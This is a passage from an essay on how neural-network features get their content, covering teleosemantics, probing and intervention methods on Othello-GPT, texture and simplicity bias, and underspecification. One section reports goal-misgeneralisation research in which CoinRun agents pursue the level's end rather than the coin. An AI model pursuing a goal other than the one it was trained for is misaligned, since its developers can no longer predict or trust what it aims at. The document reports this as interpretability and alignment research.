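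$$\log \frac{\Pr(w, c)}{\Pr(w)\Pr(c)}.$$

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies Millikan's theory to an algorithm that learns word embeddings and concludes that the embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the embedding of "dog" is about the word and its neighbours, not dogs. Mallory classes embeddings as what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe a state of affairs and direct a response to it. He also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, so a conclusion about the whole vector doesn't automatically apply to a direction within it.

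Coelho Mollo and Millière now take seriously the possibility that language models have contents that match no human concept, since the models' training differs so much from anything in our history. The right label for a feature might then be neither "dog" nor "the word 'dog'".

### Identical weights with different histories

Donald Davidson (1987) imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would, but it has no history of evolution or learning. If content depends on such a history, Swampman's states have no content, at least at first, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

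We can set up a similar case with networks. Suppose two teams label the same photographs, in which every dog is on a lead and every lead has a dog on it. One team looks for dogs and the other for leads, so they assign the same 1s and 0s. Each team then trains a network from the same starting weights. The two training runs are identical at every step and end with the same weights. If the source of the targets fixes the content, a feature in the first network means "dog" and the same feature in the second means "lead". If the feature's own responses fix it, the two features have the same content.

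The equivalent of Swampman is a file of random numbers that happens to match a trained network's weights. On the strict historical view, the features of a network with these random weights have no content, even though it would classify every photograph exactly as the trained network does. A copied file is different because it descends from a trained network, much as a rabbit's neurons descend from its parents'.

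*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that theories based only on evolutionary history will struggle to account for what artificial systems can do, and recommends Shea's broader theory. Because that theory also bases functions on contributions to a system's persistence, Swampman's states could acquire functions once they had helped keep him alive. The random file could perhaps acquire functions too, if developers kept using it because it worked, but its features would then gain content without any change in the weights.

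Someone using a label to predict a network's behaviour can ignore all these differences, since networks with identical weights give identical outputs for the same inputs. They matter when deciding whether a response is an error, because both teams' networks respond the same way to a lead without a dog, but only the first team has reason to call that response a mistake. If history does fix content, a researcher who downloads a model without any record of its training could measure everything the network does and still not know what its features mean.

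## Content from downstream use and internal structure

According to use theories, a feature's content depends on what the later parts of the network do with it. A researcher can examine this directly, without a record of the network's training. Suppose a feature makes a language model write about barking, walks and vets. On a use theory, these effects help to make the label "dog" true, however the feature came about. The later parts that act on a feature are its consumers, as in Millikan's theory, but a use theory doesn't need an explanation of their past success.

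Many theories of content combine use with tracking. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, most theories rely on an information principle, a use principle, or both. Under the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. Under the use principle, a state represents X roughly when it drives processing and behaviour directed at X. Chalmers thinks that the information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. The use principle does better with those, but often doesn't settle which of several contents a state has.

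### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas of this kind into tests. She divides a network at some layer. The earlier part turns an input $s$ into activations $h(s)$, and the later part turns those activations into an output. Let $Z$ be a property of the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The activations represent $Z$ if they meet three criteria:

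- Information: across the inputs of a task, the activations carry information about $Z$.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent $Z$ for some input.

A probe tests the first criterion. Its expected cross-entropy loss $L$ can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once the activations are known, so

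$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \ge H(Z) - L.$$

If half the subjects are singular, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the subject's number.

To test use, a researcher ablates the property by changing the activations so that probes for $Z$ give less certain predictions. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the property, so Harding requires this effect on every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for them. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before, which she calls the control condition. The researcher then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way.

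For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If ablating information about number makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, its predictions may be worse, but this isn't evidence that it used number.

The test for misrepresentation is whether correcting the activations improves the network's output. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone suggests that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To check, we change the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. This helps distinguish the network's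 errors from the probe's, because an error in the probe alone doesn't affect BERT's output.

### Why the possibility of error doesn't choose a content

These tests don't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose a network's task is to detect dogs in pictures, and one of its features is active on dogs and on foxes at dusk. If we label the feature "dog", we can correct its activity on a fox and improve the output, but if we label it "dog or fox at dusk", that activity is already correct.

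Both labels can pass the tests for information and use. We count the output as improved only because Harding stipulates that the task is to find dogs. If the task were to find any member of the dog family, the same change would make the output worse. Harding accepts that her criteria do little to explain what makes content determinate.

In a footnote to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers separates the third criterion, the possibility of misrepresentation, from the other two. He treats it as a condition that an adequate theory of content must meet, not as a principle that determines content. A theory that never allows error, such as the crude causal theory, fails this condition. But we can know that a feature can be wrong without knowing what it means. If the feature were active on a coffin, it would be wrong whether it meant "dog" or "dog or fox at dusk".

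Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the third criterion for a different reason, which is that correct representation and successful behaviour can come apart. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes criteria for beliefs, calls the misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes.)

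Yetman's point also affects how we should read Harding's correction test. In the earlier example, component $f_1$ is active on horses and on cows at night, and component $f_2$ is active only on cows at night. The network's output is $f_1 - f_2$, so for a cow at night it is correctly zero. If we "correct" $f_1$ by setting it to zero, the output becomes −1, which is worse. By Harding's test, then, $f_1$ does not misrepresent the cow as a horse. That seems right, since the network's output indicates a horse only when $f_1$ is active and $f_2$ is not.

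Yetman proposes that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. He leaves out Harding's reference to a particular task because one representation can serve many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps someone get from any point in the city to any other. This makes the account more general but removes the standard Harding used to judge an output as better or worse.

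### Othello-GPT

The best-known application of these methods is to Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 and trained only on lists of Othello moves, without the rules. Yetman reports that at its best it produced a legal next move 99.99 per cent of the time. A version trained without a quarter of the possible games did so 99.98 per cent of the time when tested on games that included the missing ones, so it can't have relied only on memorised lists.

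Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares on the Othello board from the model's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, according to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). This shows that the activations carried the information, but not that the model used it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and compute the board state from the moves.

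An intervention can test for this. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Suppose the player to move has a disc on C4, the opponent has one on D4, and E4 is empty. A disc on E4 would trap the one on D4, so the move is legal. If the disc on D4 belonged to the player to move, it would not be, unless E4 trapped discs along some other line. To test whether the model uses its representation of D4, a researcher can:

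1. give the model a list of moves that leads to this position, and record the probability of each next move;
2. give it the same list again, but add a vector to the residual stream that changes the probe's reading of D4 from the opponent's disc to the player's own;
3. compare the new probabilities with the legal moves on the original board and on the edited one.

If the model uses this information, E4 should become much less likely. Nanda and colleagues made such interventions later in 2023, adding the vector at each layer. According to Yetman, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information, because the input list of moves stayed the same and only the activations were changed.

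Nanda and colleagues also changed the probes' labels. Li and colleagues had labelled each square black, white or empty, and only non-linear probes succeeded. A linear probe worked when Nanda and colleagues labelled the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was.

A little algebra suggests why. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then $c = mt$, where 1 means black. If the activations carry $m$ and $t$ in separate directions, a linear probe for colour computes $\alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two combinations that make a disc black give $\alpha + \beta + \gamma$ and $-\alpha - \beta + \gamma$. These sum to $2\gamma$, so they can both be positive only if $\gamma$ is positive.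 By the same reasoning, the two combinations that make a disc white require $\gamma$ to be negative, so no linear probe can succeed.

This is a real case of two contents that coincide on part of the data. On Black's turns, the black discs are exactly the discs that belong to the player to move. White's turns separate the two properties, but mutual information still doesn't favour either label, because $c$ and $m$ can each be worked out from the other once we know whose turn it is. Downstream use gives a reason to prefer "mine", since the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player to move. It would also favour "mine" if one fixed vector made a disc count as the mover's on both players' turns, because a vector that meant "black" would have opposite effects on Black's and White's turns.

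Later work supported the result but limited its scope. Hazineh and colleagues also found in 2023 that a linear probe could read the board. Nanda and colleagues found that towards the end of a game the model often computed its next move before it computed the board. Almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so the model can usually find a legal move without computing the board. A feature that affects the output earlier in a game can therefore have little effect near the end.

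### What ablation and patching can miss

To ablate D4 instead of editing it, we would change the activations until the probes could no longer decode whose disc was there. The model's predictions about E4 should then become less certain, but not its predictions about moves unrelated to D4. Little or no change would be harder to interpret. Suppose two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ both carry the information, and the later layers respond whenever $f_1 + f_2 \ge 1$. When both have activity 1, we can remove either one without changing the output. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a simultaneous kitchen fire and lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. A researcher should therefore ablate the features both separately and together.

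Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. For Othello, we would find a second game in which the disc on D4 belongs to the player to move, save the model's activations on that game, and copy them into the run on the first game. But a different board requires a different list of moves, so if we copy all the activations at some layer, we copy information about the moves as well as about D4. Harding adds that this kind of patching assumes the model represents the second input correctly, which may be what we are trying to find out.

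A related method restores activations after corrupting them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes how Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to look for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris inside a language model. They first ran the model on a sentence that it completed with "Paris" and saved the activations. They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris". Finally, they restored the saved activations one place at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. Apart from those in the last layer, which mattered as expected, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most.

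Researchers could then edit that layer so that the model's output placed the tower in Rome. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see it, which suggests that the edit changed more than one sentence. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". If the edited state meant that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, we would expect it to affect the response to that prompt too. A content such as "Rome goes with mentions of the Eiffel Tower" fits this pattern of use better.

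### When a consumer can break the tie

Harding's control condition is impossible to meet when P and Q coincide throughout the data for the probes. One common way to ablate a property $Z$ is to fit a linear probe with direction $w_Z$ and remove that direction from the activations $a$:

$$a' = a - \frac{w_Z \cdot a}{\lVert w_Z \rVert^2}\,w_Z.$$

The effect on a probe for another property $Y$ is

$$w_Y \cdot a' = w_Y \cdot a - \frac{(w_Y \cdot w_Z)(w_Z \cdot a)}{\lVert w_Z \rVert^2}.$$

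The second probe is unaffected only if the two directions are at right angles or there was nothing to remove. If P and Q coincide, probes for them learn from identical labels, so the same training procedure produces the same direction for both, and removing P also removes Q. Harding mentions that researchers can look for inputs that have one property but not the other. If they still can't hold one property fixed while changing the other, she allows that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

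A consumer can sometimes help fix a feature's content. Suppose a network receives a picture taken at dusk and predicts what a camera in the same place will show the next morning. In the dusk pictures, every dog is on a lead and every lead has a dog on it. The owners take the leads off overnight, so the morning pictures show the dogs without them. Let $F$ be 1 when a feature is active on the dusk picture and 0 otherwise. A consumer predicts fur with strength $vF$ and a lead with strength $wF$. After a dusk picture with a dog, the correct values are 1 for fur and 0 for a lead, so training with squared error gives $v = 1$ and $w = 0$.

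The success of this prediction depends on the dog, not the lead. There would still have been fur in the morning if there had been a dog without a lead at dusk, but not if there had been a lead without a dog. The feature therefore means "dog" on a use theory that determines content by what the success of the consumer's prediction depends on.

The result doesn't depend on what the feature itself responds to. Let P be "dog" and Q be "lead", and consider again the four units that behave identically in training. At each step, training changes the consumer's weight $v$ by

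$$\Delta v = -\eta\,\langle (vF - y)F \rangle,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the morning picture shows fur. Since $F$ takes the same values in training whichever unit supplies it, all four units end up with the same consumer. They differ only on new dusk pictures, where the dog and the lead come apart.

| Unit's weights on dog and lead | Dog without a lead | Lead without a dog |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | predicts fur, correctly | predicts no fur, correctly |
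| (0.1, 0.9) | predicts no fur, wrongly | predicts fur, wrongly |
| (0.4, 0.4) | predicts no fur, wrongly | predicts no fur, correctly |
| (0.6, 0.6) | predicts fur, correctly | predicts fur, wrongly |

We couldn't classify the unit with weights (0.6, 0.6) by testing its causes. Given this consumer, it means "dog" and misrepresents a lead without a dog. But the unit with weights (0.1, 0.9) also means "dog", although it responds to leads. We can use its label to predict what the network will do when the unit is active, but not which new pictures will activate it.

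Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy five conditions that various theories place on representation: their internal states carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Even if they are right, these conditions might assign different contents to the same state. For example, the unit with weights (0.1, 0.9) responds to leads, but its consumer uses it to predict dogs.

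The tie remains if the consumer learns only from the dusk pictures. Suppose it outputs 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and the target is 1 for every picture of a dog on a lead. It will make no mistakes in training, but the number 1 fits "dog" and "lead" equally well. Adding a second consumer that learned to caption these pictures "a dog on a lead" wouldn't help, since every caption mentions both. To choose between the labels, we would have to ask what the annotators were looking for, and so appeal to history again.

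The favourable case also faces an objection. A consumer that treated the feature as meaning "lead" and assumed that leads come with dogs would make the same prediction, because the network has just one weight from $F$ to fur. That weight does not distinguish what the feature means from an assumption about what goes with it.

A use theorist can reply that the prediction comes true because of the dog, whatever expectation the network encodes. That seems reasonable, but it makes the content depend on facts about the world as well as on the network's weights.

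The example also relies on training that compares the consumer's output with an independent standard, the actual morning picture. For a language model in pre-training, the standard is the next token of a text, so the vector grounding problem arises again unless something else connects the model's states to the world.

### Structures that mirror the world

One proposed connection is structural correspondence, which *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* examines in detail. A map of a city has this kind of correspondence with the streets, because the distances between points on the map match the distances between places. In general, we assign each internal state $v$ to a thing $f(v)$, so that a relation $R$ among the states matches a relation $S$ among the things:

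$$R(v_1, v_2) \text{ holds exactly when } S(f(v_1), f(v_2)) \text{ holds.}$$

The relations themselves can be of different kinds. For example, closeness in activation space might correspond to similarity between colours.

Correspondences like this are easy to find. Any three states can be paired with any three cities in six ways. For each pairing, we can define $R$ to hold between two states whenever their cities share a border, so all six pairings preserve the structure perfectly. Williams therefore agrees with most structural theorists that a correspondence fixes content only if the system exploits it, so that the correspondence explains why the system succeeds at some task. Shea similarly requires internal states to stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation or correspondence, and to interact in processes that serve a task.

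The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs through the connections between these cells while the rat stays still and uses them to find a short path to a goal. If the connections matched the layout of a maze less well, the rat would choose worse routes.

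Language models contain many correspondences that might play a similar role. Williams describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared a standard map of perceived colours with language models' activations for colour words. Words for similar colours produced similar activations, although the match was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark found that activity along some directions in activation space followed the order of historical events, and activity along others matched the locations of landmarks.

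The correspondence with colours could be a by-product of a correspondence with something else. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so activations that mirror patterns of word use will also mirror colours to some extent. If the patterns of word use explain the model's success, the correspondence with colours doesn't fix the content. As in earlier cases, two properties go together in training, but here the properties are whole structures. Williams still thinks models trained only on text may represent the world, but he stresses that it is hard to find a task on which their success depends on the world and not just on text.

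A 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick gives some evidence that a model can exploit the structure of colours. As Yetman describes it, they gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they paired codes and names at random. The model did just as well (36 per cent) under a systematic rotation, which gave every colour the wrong code but preserved the relations between colours.

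The result with rotated colours is hard to explain by memorised pairs, but it also shows a limit of structure as a source of content. The rotated colours have the same relations to one another as the original ones, so the relations alone can't determine which code goes with "orange", and the examples in the prompt are what settle it.

Othello provides an exact version of this problem. If we rotate the board by 180 degrees, the four starting discs look the same, and every legal game becomes another legal game. A set of features that matches the structure of the board therefore matches the rotated board equally well, so structure alone can't determine whether a feature is about A1 or H8. The feature for A1 is connected to that square because the token "A1" in the list of moves affects it, which is a tracking relation.

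Structure can still help us choose between P and Q when a network has also learned about other things. If a feature's direction is close to those for cats and horses and far from those for ropes and harnesses, "dog" is a better label than "lead". This reasoning assumes that we already know what the neighbouring features mean, and that closeness in activation space affects how later layers process features.

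### Whether large models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a much broader claim about structure. According to the hypothesis, networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. This includes networks that process different kinds of data, so a vision model's activations for pictures and a language model's activations for their captions would become similar in structure. If this is right, it may seem less likely that each model's structure is a by-product of its own training data.

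Landau and Keren criticised the hypothesis in 2026, and Gröger and co-authors found that part of the measured convergence reflects the scale of the models. It isn't hard to see how scale could have such an effect. Suppose we run two networks on the same $n$ inputs and record $d$ activations from each, in matrices $X$ and $Y$. A common measure of similarity, linear centred kernel alignment, is

$$\frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert},$$

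where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and we first subtract each activation's average. A score of 1 means that the two structures match perfectly. If we fill both matrices with independent random numbers, the score should be near 0, but it is actually about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 activations, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 4,000. Wider networks can therefore look more alike even if they have nothing in common. One remedy is to shuffle the inputs for one network, measure the similarity again, and count only the similarity that exceeds this baseline.

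Any convergence that remains after such a correction might arise because the networks all reflect the world, or because their developers used many of the same web pages and pictures. If dogs and leads always appear together in that data, the networks' structures can match perfectly without any network having a feature that means "dog" rather than "lead". To distinguish the two, we would need to test the networks on pictures of dogs without leads and leads without dogs, and see which of them each network treats as similar to the pictures it was trained on.

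## Experiments in which two properties coincide during the model's training

In many experiments, researchers train a network on data in which two properties coincide, then give it inputs in which they no longer coincide and record which property its output follows. The result shows how the network behaves outside its training data. Whether it also shows what the network's features mean depends on the theory of content.

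### A cat with an elephant's skin

In ordinary photographs, an animal with a cat's outline also has a cat's fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two to test convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The networks had learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories.

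The test images came from style transfer, a technique that gives one picture the texture of another while mostly keeping its outlines. One image has the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin. The network ResNet-50 gave the original photograph a 71.1 per cent probability of being a tabby cat and the altered one a 63.9 per cent probability of being an Indian elephant. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images in 16 broad categories. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly, so a network that labelled the altered cat an elephant had classified the original as a cat.

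Many answers matched neither the shape nor the texture, because many of the images were hard for both networks and people. The shares below include only answers that matched one or the other.

| | Shape (%) | Texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |

Texture alone is enough to do well on ImageNet, although the dataset isn't a strict case of coextension, since nobody arranged for texture and shape to match in every photograph. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, still had the right category among its top five guesses 70.0 per cent of the time. Relying on a property that solves the training task but fails elsewhere is known as shortcut learning.

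Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. After training on these pictures, the small-patch network scored only 10.0 per cent on them, while ResNet-50 scored 79.0 per cent. In the test with conflicting images, the retrained ResNet-50 classified by shape 81 per cent of the time, up from 22 per cent. The same architecture can therefore learn to classify by either property, and here the training pictures determined which. Later work, such as *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026), has tried to get the same effect by changing the network.

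### The easier property usually wins

It is hard to know exactly how well each property predicts the category in natural photographs. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, avoided this problem by generating their own images. Each contained one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. In some training sets, two of these properties were perfectly correlated, so that every triangle might be red and every red object a triangle. The third property varied independently.

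After training, linear probes measured how well each property could be decoded from the network's upper layers. Probes can distinguish two matching properties only on images where the properties vary separately. Colour was much easier to decode than shape when those two had coincided in training, and shape was much easier to decode than texture when those two had coincided. The order was the same in two architectures.

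Hermann and Lampinen found the same order in untrained networks, whose weights were still random. How well a probe can read a property before training is a measure of ease that doesn't depend on what the network later learns. Without such a measure, the claim that networks learn the easier property would be empty, because we would call a property easy only after a network had learned it.

Hermann and Lampinen's other experiment tested whether a network would rely more on an easy property than on a more reliable but harder one. The inputs were lists of 32 ones and zeros. The first 16 carried the easy property, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried the hard one, which depends on an exclusive-or that no single linear layer can compute. The hard property agreed with the target on 90 per cent of examples. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy one agreed, then tested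 the network on data where only one of the two was informative. The network relied more on the easy property even when it agreed with the target only 80 per cent of the time. An interpreter who assumed that networks use the most reliable property would have been wrong about which property this network relied on more.

Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. One explanation Hermann and Lampinen cite is that many more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones. A later study with similar images, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found that the order in which features are learned and their position also influence how a network represents them.

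These results don't give a fixed ranking of properties. In Hermann and Lampinen's generated images, a probe could decode shape better than texture, while networks trained on ImageNet favored texture over shape in their answers. The two studies used different pictures and different measures, so they don't contradict each other. The claim that texture is easier than shape is at best true of some data sets.

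The learning rate, which scales the steps in gradient descent, can also affect which property a network relies on. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on data in which a complex property always predicted the category and a simple one nearly always did. In one data set, the category was the shape of a handwritten digit, and the digit's colour disagreed with it in only 2.5 per cent of the training images. Networks trained with a larger learning rate relied more on the complex property. Barsbey and colleagues trace this partly to the large errors that such networks make on the few conflicting images. This mechanism couldn't help if the two properties coincided in every training image, because there would be no conflicting images.

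Simplicity bias gives an interpreter some reason to suspect, before testing anything, that the feature means "red" rather than "triangle". But if the annotators were sorting the pictures by shape, a theory that bases content on where the training labels came from would still assign "triangle".

### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game for testing how well such agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin, which is the only source of reward. The coin is at the far right in every level, so reaching the coin always means reaching the right-hand end.

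In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents keep their skills in the new levels but appear to pursue a different goal.

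An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so a raw success rate can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, which got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

The coin in training was also next to a wall, so at least three candidates for the agent's goal coincided: the coin, the wall and the rightward direction. Langosco and colleagues tested them separately in the agent's two parts, the critic and the actor. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. The actor chooses the moves. When they made the end wall permeable, the actor went through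 it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic therefore tracked the wall and the actor tracked the direction, even though they had learned together from the same rewards. Any single account of what the agent represents as its goal would be wrong about at least one of the two parts.

In another test, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents again favoured colour over shape, going for the gem 89 per cent of the time (in 102 trials), excluding trials in which the line blocked the way to the gem.

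A little variety in training can change what the agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents did far better at finding it in new places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, originally always in the top right corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it, so a property can still influence an agent after it stops predicting reward perfectly.

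### Readable but unused

A network that comes to rely on one of two coinciding properties can still retain information about the other. In many of the networks Hermann and Lampinen trained, probes could partly decode the property the network relied on less, although sometimes less well than before training.

Hermann and Lampinen report that *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found shape easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet. Yet when shape and texture conflict, such networks mostly classify images by texture. A researcher who had only the decoding results might well conclude that the layers mainly represent shape.

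ResNet-50 still gave the shape answer in 22.1 per cent of the cases in the table above, so it would be too strong to say that the network makes no use of shape. The test with conflicting images shows which property influences the answer more. To show that the weaker property has no influence, a researcher would have to ablate it and find that the answers did not change.

In the exclusive-or experiment, by contrast, probes could decode the hard property reliably only when the network was using it, and non-linear probes did little better than linear ones. Probes could still read single input values with about 80 per cent accuracy, so the network kept information about the values needed to compute the property but mostly not about their combination. An easy property stayed fairly readable even when it didn't help predict the target. So whether an unused property remains readable depends a good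 deal on how hard it is to compute.

More recent work on classifiers that fail for some groups of people or objects gives indirect evidence of unused information. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, took trained classifiers and left everything before the output layer alone. If $e(x)$ is the list of activations that reaches the output layer and $f(x)$ is the original output, the corrected output is

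$$f(x) + A^\top V^\top e(x).$$

$V$ picks out a few directions along which the activations vary most, with extra weight on the examples the classifier did badly on. Training adjusts only the numbers in $A$. On a set of hospital records, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 72.1 to 78.2 per cent. Because $e(x)$ was the same before and after, the information behind the improvement must have been in the activations already. The old output layer may not have used this information, or may just have weighted it badly. The groups in those records were combinations of race and gender that appeared too rarely in the data, which is a different problem from two properties that coincide.

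Use theories and purely informational theories disagree about properties that we can decode from a network but that the network does not use. On a purely informational theory, a direction from which we can decode shape represents shape whatever the later layers do with it. Harding's criteria require the network to use the information for its task, so the direction would not represent shape if the later layers did not use it. If developers later froze the network and trained a new output layer on a task that requires shape, then on a use theory the same direction would start to represent shape, even though its weights and responses had not changed.

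### When repeated runs differ

Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the random seed determines them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when only the seed changes. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those networks may still behave differently on other data.

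They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for an average of $D$ days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. Two such pairs can fit the early data equally well yet predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The unit with two weights had the same problem, since only the sum of its weights mattered in training.

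D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of copies disagreed on an average of 50.9 per cent of the pictures, compared with 24.5 per cent for ImageNet pictures of the same categories.

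They found the same pattern in language models. They trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The scores of all 100 models agreed closely with human judgements, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To find out how far each model relied on gender stereotypes, D'Amour and colleagues compared its score for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its score for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". They did this for many professions and correlated the differences with the actual share of women in each. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, and it had little to do with how accurate the model was. (These models had 340 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so the spread in current models could be larger or smaller.)

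But runs don't always differ. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour from agents trained with different seeds, and Hermann and Lampinen found a preference for colour over shape even across architectures. D'Amour and colleagues explain part of this by noting that networks sometimes do better on the training data with a shortcut than without it, so every good run will use it. In one medical data set, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and those judgements may have rested on information that wasn't in the pictures. A network could therefore do best by using the ink.

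That doesn't explain the agents' behavior, because the original CoinRun levels gave them no more reward for going right than for going to the coin. The likely explanation is simplicity bias, and the two-weight unit shows how this could work. When P and Q are equally strong inputs, the starting weights decide which one the unit detects. Suppose instead that the network records Q's presence as 3 rather than 1, and that training raises the weights until the two properties together contribute 1. Q then contributes 0.78 if the starting weights are (0.1, −0.1), and 1.02 if they are (−0.1, 0.1). P never contributes more than 0.22, so the unit, which fires at 0.5, detects Q in both cases. A large enough difference in how easy two properties are to learn can therefore outweigh chance differences in the starting weights.

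Even networks that use the same property may represent it differently. Hermann and Lampinen compared how networks from separate training runs arranged the same images in activation space. The average correlation between arrangements was 0.62 for networks trained to recognise shape and 0.41 for networks trained to recognise texture, which was the harder task.

If the random seed can change what a feature responds to, a label that a researcher has tested on one trained network is only a guess about the corresponding feature in another copy, even if their test scores are similar. On a theory that bases content on the source of the targets, however, the 50 copies of ResNet-50 don't differ in content, because they all learned from the same photographs with the same categories.

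### Whether the new responses are errors

Most of these experiments measured outputs rather than hidden features. But the output unit for "elephant" also has an activity, so we can ask what it represents. It was active on elephants in ImageNet and on a cat with an elephant's skin in the test with conflicting images.

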